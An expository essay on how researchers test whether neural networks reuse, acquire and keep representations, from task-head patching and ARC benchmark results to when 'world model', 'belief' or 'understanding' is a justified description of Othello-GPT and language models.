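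Yang and colleagues call such heads lexical task heads because their outputs describe the task in words. They looked for these heads in two styles of prompt, one that gives an instruction, as in "The capital city of Japan is", and one that gives examples, as in "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". A head qualified for a style if at least one of its ten strongest words described the task in at least a tenth of the prompts. Across 17 tasks, the two styles shared 73% of these heads on average.

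This figure compares two ways of asking for the same thing, so it is closer to evidence for recognition than to evidence that one representation serves different tasks. The test for a lexical task head is also lenient, since a head could produce "cities" merely because the prompt mentions London and Seoul.

To check that the heads perform the same function in both prompt styles, Yang and colleagues averaged their outputs over many prompts, which removes particular answers such as "Tokyo". They then patched the averages into the prompt "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task. Averages from instructions and from examples improved accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though the two tasks share some heads.

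The patches worked best when the researchers amplified them, and the heads accounted for about 10% to 90% of task performance, depending on the task. Davidson and colleagues found in 2025 that function vectors, another kind of signal that can make a model perform a task, came from mostly different heads for instructions than for examples. The same model may therefore share one kind of task signal between prompting styles but not another.

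A shared representation doesn't guarantee equal performance either. Llama's accuracy at giving the opposites of the same words varied by a factor of four across prompts. Prompts that led to wrong answers tended to activate the lexical task heads less strongly, and amplifying those heads corrected some of the errors.

### Moving a function between programming languages

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, patched values between tasks that differ more. They asked language models to write short programs, such as one that adds up the digits of a number, in ten programming languages. Their hypothesis was that a model's state Z is roughly a sum of separate contributions:

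Z ≈ Z₀ + Z_function + Z_language + Z_strategy

Suppose the model's state for a programming task is the sum of Z₀, which is common to every task, and separate vectors for the function, the language and the strategy (iteration or recursion). Subtracting the state for "add the digits, in Java" from the state for "multiply the digits, in Java" would then leave only the change of function. Adding that difference to the state for "add the digits, in Ruby" should make the model write a Ruby program that multiplies digits.

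Christensen and colleagues ended every prompt with the same formatting instruction. After the model had read the whole prompt, they stopped it from attending to the task description, so it had to rely on what it had stored at the final tokens. They edited the state at those tokens and ran the resulting program on six tests. To test reuse, they calculated each change of function only from languages other than the one the model had to write in.

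These edits generally worked almost as well as edits calculated from the same language. Two separately calculated edits could also add a function and a language to a prompt that named neither. Changing function, language and strategy together was much harder. The pattern held for three language models and for RWKV-7, a recurrent network, but not for Pythia-6.9b, which had little training on code.

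This is stronger evidence of reuse than overlapping heads, because the model's own later processing took a value from one setting and produced the right program in another. The shared board in the MetaOthello networks passed a similar test. But Christensen and colleagues tested a narrow range of cases. They chose the three language models from 26 because they kept the most information at the final tokens, and used four functions that these models could already write without seeing the description. The prompts also described each function with identical wording, which probably helped the transfer.

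Some edits changed more than intended. An edit for iteration calculated from Haskell made the model write an iterative Java program, but the program's style was closer to Haskell than when the model was asked directly for iteration in Java. The strategy value evidently included something about Haskell as well.

A failed transfer can mean that the researcher tested the wrong location in the network. Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sequences, each with one of three "functions" and one of eight "languages". One model could attend only to the latest eight tokens, and the other to the whole sequence. The two models predicted the sequences about equally well, but combined edits succeeded 99% of the time in the first and 9% in the second. The model with full attention could always attend to earlier tokens, so storing the function at later ones would have helped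 it little. Even when a prompt specified the right function and language, this model passed only 8% of the tests once the researchers stopped it from attending to that description. Its low score shows that the tested location held no reusable state, but the model could have held one elsewhere.

### Representations available to many processes

A network would have a particularly strong form of reuse if many of its processes could read the same set of representations. Global workspace theory proposes such an arrangement for the brain, in which specialised processes work largely in isolation and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read.

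*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026 along with a summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports something similar in language models. The researchers looked for representations that a model could easily put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activation h would affect the final activation at the same position and later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts:

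J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the matrix that the model normally uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token, and "norm" is the usual rescaling step. The method, called the Jacobian lens, lists words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

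The researchers then tested whether these representations had other features associated with conscious access in people. They report that the model can activate the representations when instructed, reason with them and use the same content in different operations. Only a small part of the model's activity takes this form. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still produced fluent language and understood its input, but it had difficulty with more complex internal reasoning. Grammatical agreement may therefore not need the workspace.

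The paper also finds that these representations interact with the model's weights more broadly than others do, as expected if many processes write to and read from them. Part of this breadth may be due to the method, because the lens selects directions for their average effect on the output over many contexts. The effects of suppression are stronger evidence of shared use because they are harder to explain by the method.

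The comparison with the brain is partial. The researchers found no clearly separate processors competing for access, and information moves through the layers in a single pass instead of circulating. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. The paper takes no position on whether language models have subjective experience. To claim that a model reuses a particular concept, a researcher would still need to swap its value in several tasks and check that each answer changes accordingly.

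### Similar representations, separate uses

Researchers sometimes infer reuse from the similarity of two sets of activations. A popular measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two representations arrange the same inputs. Its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X and Y holds the activation for one input, with the average subtracted. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall size.

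Two representations can have a high CKA even if one lacks the information that a task needs. Suppose one activation is (3a, n) and another is (3a, 0), where n encodes whether a noun is singular or plural, a encodes an unrelated property, and each is independently 1 or −1. Their CKA is 81 / (√82 × 9), or about 0.99, although the second activation contains no information about whether the noun is singular or plural.

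*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows that trained networks can have similar representations without sharing them. Park gave transformers questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers, in seven tasks such as finding the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. Separate networks trained on two or three tasks developed similar representations of the cities, with a CKA of about 0.85 in the later layers, even when they had no task in common. Neither network could have been using the other's representation.

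Park then trained one network on all seven tasks, and its activations formed a recognisable map of the world. He added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network, mostly with examples from a single task for the new cities. After fine-tuning on angles, the network could use the new cities to some extent in every task. After fine-tuning on distances, it could use them only for distances. A clear map of the original cities therefore did not ensure that the network could use a city learned through one task in the others.

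This doesn't prove that the seven tasks use separate maps. Fine-tuning may have stored the new cities in a different form from the old ones, which the network couldn't use for the other tasks. A more direct test would copy an original city's location from a distance question into an angle question and check whether the answer changes to match. Similarity was still informative, since the more alike two tasks' representations were in networks trained on each task alone, the better the new cities tended to transfer between those tasks in the combined network.

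## Establishing the capacity to acquire and keep new representations

Park's network learned its 100 invented cities through fine-tuning, which changed its parameters. Its skill with those cities doesn't show whether it could learn a new city from information in its input while its parameters were frozen. Wu argues that skill with an existing representation, however complete, never shows by itself that a network can acquire a new one this way.

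### Two map users

Suppose two systems have the same accurate map of six locations and run the same route-finding program. Both answer every question about the map correctly, including new ones. Both then receive reports about a different place, whose six locations have the same names. The reports cover all 15 pairs of locations and include whether a passage connects each pair. One system records the reports in a new map, while the other keeps its old one.

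If the shortest route from A to F on the old map is A–B–C–F and the new place has a passage straight from A to F, the first system will find the direct route and the second will still answer A–B–C–F. Before the reports arrived, no test on the old map could have distinguished the two systems, however long or difficult it was.

Wu's proof turns this into a general argument:

1. Assume a finite number of possible maps. Any two of them differ on at least one question, and each full set of reports fits only one map.
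2. A procedure therefore exists that goes from any set of reports to the right map. Give it to the first system.
3. Give the second system a procedure that leaves its map unchanged.
4. Both systems start with the same map and the same route-finding program, so they agree on every question about that map.
5. After reports of a different map, the first system answers everything correctly. The second gets at least one question wrong, because the two maps differ somewhere.

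A system can be fully skilled at using one map without being able to acquire another. For example, someone could let a system learn its first map and then disable its learning mechanism.

### Six possible rules

Wu's second example separates several ways of acquiring something new. A device may have a trigger (T), a gate (G), a shield (S) and a charge (C), which makes sixteen combinations. One of six rules decides which devices belong to a category. This is how the rules classify six of the devices:

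| Device has | T and C | (T or G) and C | T, no S | (T or G), no S | C, no S | Two or more of T, G, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C only | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| G only | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| G, S, C | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| T only | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| T, S, C | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| T, G | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

No two columns are the same, so the six labels identify the rule. If only the third and fifth devices belong, the rule must be "(T or G) and C". A system that adopts this rule can classify the ten combinations it hasn't seen.

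The labels are enough only because the system starts with six candidate rules. There are 65,536 ways to sort sixteen combinations into members and non-members, and 1,024 of them fit the six labels. A claim that a system can learn from examples should therefore state the range of rules it can learn.

Suppose the system starts with the rule "T and C" and the new rule is "(T or G) and C". A researcher could test four capacities:

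| Capacity | What the system receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition from a specification | The new rule in words | Classify devices by that rule |
| Acquisition from observations | The six labelled devices | Classify the other ten |
| Choosing observations | A limited number of requests for labels | Request labels that identify the rule |
| Retention | A reset, with no reminder of the rule or the labels | Classify devices by the new rule again |

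A system can pass any of the first three tests and fail the next. It might install any rule it receives in words but have no procedure for inferring a rule from labels. Or it might learn perfectly from the six labels but, when allowed to choose sixteen requests, use them all on the device with no features, which every rule excludes. Three well-chosen requests are enough, for example one about the device with G and C, one about the device with T, S and C, and one about the device with T and G. Two can't be enough, because two yes-or-no answers distinguish at most four rules.

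The choice of questions also matters, because the old and new rules disagree on only two of the sixteen devices. A system that never learned the new rule, or lost it in the reset, would still classify the other 14 correctly, including nine of the ten unseen devices. A score of 90% on unseen devices would therefore not be evidence of learning. Only the unseen device with just a gate and a charge would distinguish this system from one that had learned and kept the new rule.

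### Learning from examples in a prompt

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the parameters as holding a general procedure from training, and the activations as holding what the model has extracted from the current prompt.

An early account of how this can work came from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Suppose a prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a rule y = Wx, and the network has to predict y for a new x. Ordinary training would start from W = 0 and take a step of size η that reduces the squared error. After one step, the prediction is

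ŷ = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

An attention head without its usual normalising step can compute this sum directly. It weights each yᵢ by how well xᵢ matches the new x, then adds up the results. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with η = 0.4 and a new x of 3, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which agrees with the rule y = 2x.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a one-layer network of this kind on a new rule each time. It performed as well as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched their construction. The frozen network could therefore acquire a new linear rule from observations. They expected their result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) adds that explanations of this type don't cover when learning carries over to other prompt formats.

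In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) show that two different mechanisms can look like learning from a prompt. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can predict such a sequence by identifying which training chain produced it and using the stored probabilities for that chain. It can also predict the next state from what followed the current state earlier in the sequence. Both methods adapt to the prompt, but only the second works for a chain that wasn't in the training set.

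The networks memorised the training chains and failed on new ones when there were fewer than about 94. Above that number, they abruptly learned the general method, but for an intermediate range of chain counts they later drifted back to memorising, so the result again depends on which checkpoint is tested. When Gibson and colleagues patched a memorising network's internal summary of one chain into a sequence from another, the network predicted the next state as if the sequence came from the first chain.

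Wu's six-rule learner resembles the memorising network, since it selects from rules it already has. This capacity is worth reporting, but it is narrower than learning new rules from examples. To distinguish selecting a stored rule from learning a new one, a researcher has to test the network on targets that were absent from training. The speed at which a network adapts is a poor guide, because recognising a stored chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating a new one.

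### Told the layout, or left to work it out

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, ran something close to the map-user test on real language models. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and gave the model a list of the words along a random walk across it. As the list grew, the model's activations for words on neighbouring squares became more alike, until the arrangement of the activations reflected the grid. They then added examples of a rule to the prompt, such as moving two squares down, and asked the model to apply it to another word.

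The four open models that Lepori and colleagues tested did badly. Their best results were about 40%, on a four-by-four grid. For rules that moved one square, guessing a neighbour seen in the walk would give about 30%. When the prompt instead stated the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75%, so learning the rule from examples wasn't the main obstacle. Longer walks and examples of successful answers didn't help. They conclude that the layout in the activations was largely inert, meaning it was there but the models couldn't use it for the new task.

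Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, showed the same gap, but larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash were almost perfect when told the layout, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids they had to infer from a walk. Both models date from 2025, and later ones may do better. In the systems tested, though, success with a specification poorly predicted success with observations that contained the same information.

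### Which part of the system finds the rule

ARC puzzles test rule induction more broadly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the test-taker has to make the same change to another grid. The rule is not stated, so success is evidence that the test-taker learned it from the examples. But the systems that solve these puzzles often include much more than a network. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the main advance of 2025 was the refinement loop, which repeatedly improves a candidate program or model using feedback.

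These scores are for ARC-AGI-2, the second set of puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported the Claude result in December 2025 and lists CompressARC among its prize-winning papers. The other two come from Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* and a survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

| System | Bearer of the capacity | Score |
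|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | A training process that runs on one puzzle, with no earlier training | About 4% |
| AlexNot | A search program with no neural network | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | A frozen language model that reasons in text before answering | 37.6% |
| An ensemble | Several models together | 72.9% |

The scores aren't strictly comparable, because AlexNot's score is for the public puzzles, but its success shows that a program can induce some of these rules without any learned representation. When a language model proposes programs and a search procedure tests them, the search may deserve part of the credit. Wu would credit the whole system, which consists of the model, the search, the selection of candidates and the interpreter that runs them. A researcher could find out what the model contributes by keeping the search and replacing the model's proposals with random ones.

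### Finding out by acting

The first two ARC sets give the system examples. ARC-AGI-3 gives it a game without instructions, and the system has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. ARC-AGI-3 therefore also tests whether a system can choose informative observations. The score depends on how many moves the system makes compared with a human baseline, as well as on how many games it solves.

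ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports results for the same model with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and controls what it can see of its own past. The standard harness keeps only the notes that Astra selects to carry forward. The other also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other. At low effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Both harnesses used the same frozen network, so most of the shortfall with the standard one seems to come from what Astra lost between moves, not from an inability to work out the games.

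With the fuller memory, Astra at the highest effort used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels. A system that kept making uninformative moves couldn't do that. But the count includes both moves that explore a game and moves that carry out a plan, so it doesn't measure exploration separately. A direct test would be to give a second copy of Astra a record of someone else's exploratory moves and check whether it learned as much from them as the first copy did from its own.

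Interpreting a score also requires knowing what help the player received from others. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5.6 scored 100 on the public games, and that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 after learning from manuals written by the first agent. This is a company's account of its own product. If it's right, Gemini's nearly equal score is evidence that it can learn a game with a manual, but doesn't show that it could have discovered the rules alone.

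### Keeping what was learned

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported a similar effect of memory in GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own runs on the public games, the model scored 13.3% when the harness discarded its reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages. It scored 38.3% when the harness kept the reasoning and summarised long histories. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

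These results concern retention within one game. No experiment is needed to show that a frozen network by itself can't retain anything after a full reset, because with the same parameters and the same prompt it computes exactly the same scores as it did before it learned. Retention across sessions has to belong to a larger system that combines the network with either a memory that restores its notes or a training process that changes its parameters.

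A change to the parameters survives a reset, but it may not reach every judgement that should follow from it. After an edit to its definition of the device category, for example, a model might recite "(T or G) and C" and still exclude a device with only a gate and a charge. Wu describes two studies of this problem. ConceptEdit (Wang and colleagues, 2024) edited models' definitions of concepts, examined the effect on their knowledge of particular instances, and reported difficulties with the methods it tried. RelEdit (Niu and colleagues, 2025) also tested related reasoning and found advantages for a method that keeps the edit in a memory and supplies it in the prompt. With that method, the bearer of the capacity is the network together with the memory. In both studies the researchers supplied the new definition, so even a perfect edit wouldn't show that the model could have found the definition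 from examples.

### Two objections

Wu's proof shows that using a map doesn't guarantee the ability to make one, and Wu mostly concedes the objection that nobody believes it does. The published claims Wu examines are qualified, and Wu doesn't call them fallacious, but argues that even a correct claim needs a stated scope. One possible case is enough to refute a logical guarantee, so the proof holds even if the second map user fails only because Wu defined it that way. Such a case would not be evidence about any real model.

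Both replies are fair. Evidence about real models has to come from experiments, and the experiments with grids and Markov chains show that such gaps do occur in trained networks.

The other objection is that scientists routinely infer more than they have tested. If a model succeeds at thousands of varied tasks, a general capacity to learn may be the best explanation, even if someone can imagine a system with the same record and no such capacity. Wu accepts this form of inference, but adds that tasks that only apply existing representations can't directly test how a system acquires new ones. The inference needs further support, such as evidence of successful acquisition or a known link between the mechanisms for using representations and those for learning them.

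That seems right, and the Markov chains show why variety alone is not enough. A network that has memorised 50 chains can handle endless new sequences from those 50, so a researcher who tested only such sequences might mistake it for a general learner. Astra's record is better evidence because Astra had to work out the rules of each game as it played. The record suggests that Astra, with its memory, could learn other games of this kind. ARC Prize points out that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, so other tests would be needed to show that Astra can cope with noisy evidence or choose its own questions.

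## When a result justifies the words concept, world model, belief or understanding

When an experiment shows that editing a value changes the predicted moves, people usually go on to say that the system has a concept, has a model of the world, believes something or understands it. Each of these words adds a claim beyond the result, and that claim needs its own evidence.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2023), in *Does AI Understand the World?*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, called the Othello experiments a "compelling demonstration" that large language models build world models. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves, yet its activations appeared to represent the board and the legal moves. Ng had little doubt that models trained on human text build world models too. For instance, he found it hard to explain otherwise why a model that learns to follow instructions in English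 can often follow them in other languages. He concluded that language models understand the world "to some extent", but warned that there is no agreed scientific test of understanding.

One of the Othello researchers was more reserved in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, which compares the network to a crow that has listened to people playing the game. The article claims only that the crow has a representation of the game that people can interpret and control. It doesn't comment on whether the crow understands what it hears, and the crow may have no idea what makes a good move or what it means to play a game.

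In his letter, Ng draws conclusions about language models in general from one small network, and about understanding from world models. The evidence for these two inferences differs a good deal in strength.

### World model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that researchers can test. Let w be the state of the world. An observation α(w) becomes the network's input, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns that input into activations. The activations contain a world model if a simple function g can read from them a simplified description of the world, φ(w):

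g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

For Othello-GPT, w is a game in progress, α maps it to its list of moves, g is a linear probe, and φ(w) labels each square as mine, yours or empty. The equation means that the board decoded from the activations matches the actual board. Real networks satisfy it only approximately.

The researcher has to choose in advance which functions count as simple, because a powerful enough function g, like a powerful probe, could compute the board state on its own. If only linear functions count, Othello-GPT's world model represents discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white.

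Some trivial cases still pass, and Li and colleagues add two conditions to exclude them. Under one, a world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can read the same description directly from the input. For example, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding such a map inside a language model doesn't show that the model learned it in this sense. Similarly, for a physical system with n variables, 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the state of the whole system, so a network that predicts the next reading may seem to have learned hidden variables that its input already contained.

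A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function can compute it from the network's output. If a network's task is to judge whether a review is positive, we should expect to find that judgement in its activations, and it doesn't count as emergent.

Othello-GPT does well on both conditions. Probes made far more errors on an untrained copy, which suggests that the board can't easily be decoded from the list of moves alone. Different boards can allow the same legal moves, so even perfect predictions of legal moves wouldn't determine the whole board.

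Neither condition requires the network to use its world model, so Li and colleagues also define a *causal* world model as one that determines some aspect of the output. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. Fixing that neuron at 0 made the network generate negative text, and fixing it at 1 made it generate positive text. The neuron determines the tone but not the next character, so the world model is causal but not *causally complete*, which would require it to determine the entire output. That may be possible for a network that only does modular addition.

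By these standards, the Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games has a learned, emergent and causal world model of the board. Ng's description of the network is right, but his letter mentions only what the activations appeared to capture and leaves out the better evidence, which comes from edits to the network's representation of the board.

His claim about language models needs more evidence. The language models that Yuan and Søgaard tested learned the board from Othello games, so they don't show what a model learns from ordinary text. Li and colleagues also define a *local* world model, which holds only for some inputs, and speculate that this is the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system. If so, "language models build world models" is a separate claim for each subject, and evidence about board games does little to support the claim about chemistry.

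Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, uses a stricter definition of a world model, requiring a compressed model that captures causal structure and that a system can run forward to make predictions. Li and colleagues' definition deliberately leaves out the effects of actions, and the board edits don't test whether Othello-GPT can simulate a move before making it. A third standard is behavioural. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes research, presented in 2025, on whether systems that predict well in one domain can apply what they have learned to a slightly different one. In the examples studied, they mostly couldn't. A system could fail that test and still contain a causal world model of its original domain, so writers who use the term should say which standard they mean.

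### Concept

Does Othello-GPT have a concept of its own discs? The answer depends on what having a concept requires.

On an undemanding account, understanding requires only recognition. Beckmann and Queloz credit a model with conceptual understanding when one internal feature connects the different ways a thing appears. Othello-GPT's state for "D4 is mine" partly qualifies, because it tracks the disc through many sequences of moves and affects the model's predictions. But the network receives moves in only one notation, so researchers can't test the state with photographs or descriptions of the board, the way Templeton and colleagues tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

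Other philosophers, including Elisabeth Camp, also require systematic recombination. Someone who can think that D4 is mine and E5 is yours should be able to think the reverse. The successful edits to impossible boards are good evidence that the network's representations can be recombined in this way.

These results are weaker evidence that the network has a single concept of "mine". The researchers read the state of each square separately, so the network might have 64 unrelated distinctions, one for each square. A researcher could test this by taking the part of the activation that marks D4 as "mine", applying it to another square, and checking whether the moves the network predicts as legal change accordingly.

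It must also be possible to apply a concept wrongly. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can judge the application right or wrong. That condition adds very little, since people can also judge a thermometer's reading. Others say that a state can be wrong only if it has the function of representing something. Beckmann and Queloz cite an argument by Coelho Mollo and Millière that training gives internal states such functions, because it selects them for their effects much as evolution selects traits. On this view, if Othello-GPT marks an opponent's disc as "mine", it has made a mistake by the standard established by its training.

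The analogy with evolution is imperfect because mutations are random, whereas training adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces error. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find this difference irrelevant because both processes establish what counts as working normally. Even so, a system whose states can be wrong may be unable to notice the errors. Wu treats the ability to identify and correct misrepresentations as a separate capacity, which needs separate evidence.

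### Belief

A belief is something a thinker takes to be true and acts on. Researchers can find out what people believe by offering them bets or paying them for accurate forecasts, but these methods rely on money, which a language model can't spend. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look inside the model for a state that marks statements as true or false. They propose four standards for calling such a state a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

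The state should be accurate about things that the model can be expected to know, because true beliefs are supposed to explain its success. Accuracy isn't enough, because a probe might detect a property that correlates with truth, such as being believed by most Westerners or being easy to verify online. Azaria and Mitchell's probes showed this problem when a set of common facts was negated and their accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60%.

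The state should also be coherent. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. It should also be consistent on combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent state shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true.

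Uniformity means that the same method of reading the state works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly because a representation of truth that changed with every topic would be of little use to anyone studying the model. They cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found different truth directions even for closely related kinds of statement.

Finally, the model should use the state as a belief. Suppose someone asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If a researcher shifts the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model might recommend the newspaper. This is harder to test than grammatical number, which determines the correct verb form, because what a believer says also depends on its goals. A liar, for example, uses true beliefs to decide what false things to say.

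Accuracy and use correspond roughly to Harding's criteria of information and use. The word "belief" also requires coherence and uniformity. Othello-GPT's record of the board is accurate and the network uses it, but the record covers a single subject, and the network has no way to express "D4 is mine or E5 is yours". The evidence therefore justifies saying "Othello-GPT represents D4 as mine" but not "Othello-GPT believes that D4 is mine".

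Goldstein and Levinstein make the most favourable case for larger models. They go through five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation:

- The states carry information about the world.
- They affect behaviour.
- They take part in something like ordinary reasoning.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They result from a process of selection.

They argue that language models satisfy all five, with Othello-GPT as a main example. One experiment they cite bears on whether the network had memorised its games. Every Othello game begins with one of four moves. When researchers excluded one of these openings from the training data, the network did equally well on games that began with it.

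But Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs. Nearly every theory also requires beliefs to combine with desires to produce stable patterns of action, and a small change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. In reply, they suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals, or that the changes in behavior might serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Their evidence about action comes from GPT-3 and GPT-4 playing simple bargaining games, so newer systems that pursue a goal through hundreds of steps would provide a better test. Othello-GPT is a poor candidate for having beliefs, because it learned from random legal moves and has no apparent goal that a belief could help it pursue.

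### Only a useful description?

Someone could accept all these experiments and still say that "the network represents the board" is only a convenient summary of a lot of arithmetic.

This is less of an objection for belief if one accepts the view of interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. They think that a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in complex ways that beliefs and desires best explain, and that it doesn't need any special kind of internal state. For them, a description in terms of beliefs can be both useful and true.

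Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends a more definite claim about representation, namely that it is part of how language models produce some of their behaviour. The rival explanation is that they memorise text and look up likely continuations, as if in an enormous table. For Yetman, a state represents a feature if four things are true:

- The state carries information about the feature.
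- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances.
- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

A map of Toronto illustrates the conditions. The map carries information about the streets, but someone who can use it only to wipe up spills can't exploit that information. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody's behaviour towards the ink depends on it. The user doesn't have to succeed, so the map still represents the streets for someone who reliably gets lost because they always hold it upside down.

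These conditions answer the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that machine-learning researchers make the word "representation" meaningless by applying it to almost anything between input and output. They also explain why representations are worth mentioning. Saying that a squirrel represents a bird feeder's location explains how it keeps reaching the feeder, whereas an explanation in terms of individual nerve cells would be different for every route the squirrel took.

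The Othello edits favour Yetman's view over table look-up, because a table of games and replies would have no separate entry for an individual disc that a researcher could change. Someone might still say that "representation" is merely a good name for whatever makes the edits work, but that position predicts the same results as Yetman's, so no experiment of this kind will decide between them. Yetman stays neutral on whether these representations amount to concepts or beliefs, or enable understanding.

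### Understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, according to what a model connects:

| Kind | What the model connects | Evidence that would support it | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | A feature that is sensitive, specific and used | Partly, within one notation |
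| State-of-the-world | Facts about how things currently stand | A represented state that changes with events and guides the output | Yes, for the board |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | A compact mechanism that produces the answers | Doubtful, since many neurons follow local rules |

The last column applies their scheme to the evidence on the synthetic network. It gives a definite meaning to Ng's "to some extent", at least for Othello. The network that adds by rotation is a much better example of principled understanding. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that the same model contains both sophisticated mechanisms and crude shortcuts, so evidence of understanding on one task doesn't carry over to other tasks.

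Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, quote Ng's letter as an example of the view they oppose, that having a world model amounts to understanding. They object that a system can track every state correctly and still miss the explanation, though they don't deny that AI systems could understand.

Their clearest case comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. If the number has a divisor, a certain row of dominoes falls. Someone enters 641, and the row stays up. A system that tracks each domino can determine that the first one in the row stayed up because nothing knocked it over, and can trace this back through the whole machine. But the row stayed up because 641 is prime, which isn't in any list of standing and fallen dominoes.

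They make the same point about proofs and scientific theories. A reader can check every line of a proof without seeing why the argument proceeds that way. A student can picture electrons jumping between orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

One could reply that a world model can include "641 is prime" as one of its states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that this makes the idea of a world model impossible to refute, because one can always add the missing state. Their answer works against the general claim that world models explain understanding, but less well against a claim about a particular network. A researcher who says that a network represents primality has to find the state, swap its value and get the predicted change in the output, and any of these steps can fail.

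The objection still holds in one respect, because understanding often involves abilities that no single state guarantees. For proofs, Gupta and Pruthi borrow a list of these abilities from the philosopher Jeremy Avigad. It includes picking out the key step, explaining why a step was natural and giving an overview of the argument. Researchers can test a chatbot for these abilities. Othello-GPT can only predict moves, so it can't explain why a move is legal, and the evidence doesn't suggest that it understands the game in this sense.

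Ng's letter also mentions John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese handles Chinese text by following a rulebook. A common reply is that the person doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of person, rulebook and paper does. This reply concerns what understands, the person or the system. It removes a reason for denying that a system understands, but it isn't evidence that any system does.

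Wu concludes that Ng's statement is justified if "understanding" refers to the network's use of its representation of the board, but needs more support if it suggests that the trained network could learn another game. Li and colleagues would rather ask whether a network has a world model by their definition than whether it "understands". That is good advice for reporting an experiment, but people will still ask about understanding, and a writer can give them a useful answer by naming the kind of understanding and the evidence for it.

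### A guide to wording

The sentences below suppose that each experiment on Othello-GPT succeeded, with suitable controls.

| Finding | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| **Decodable:** a linear probe reads the board from the activations | "The activations contain the board in a form that a linear probe can read." | "The network consults a model of the board when it predicts a move." |
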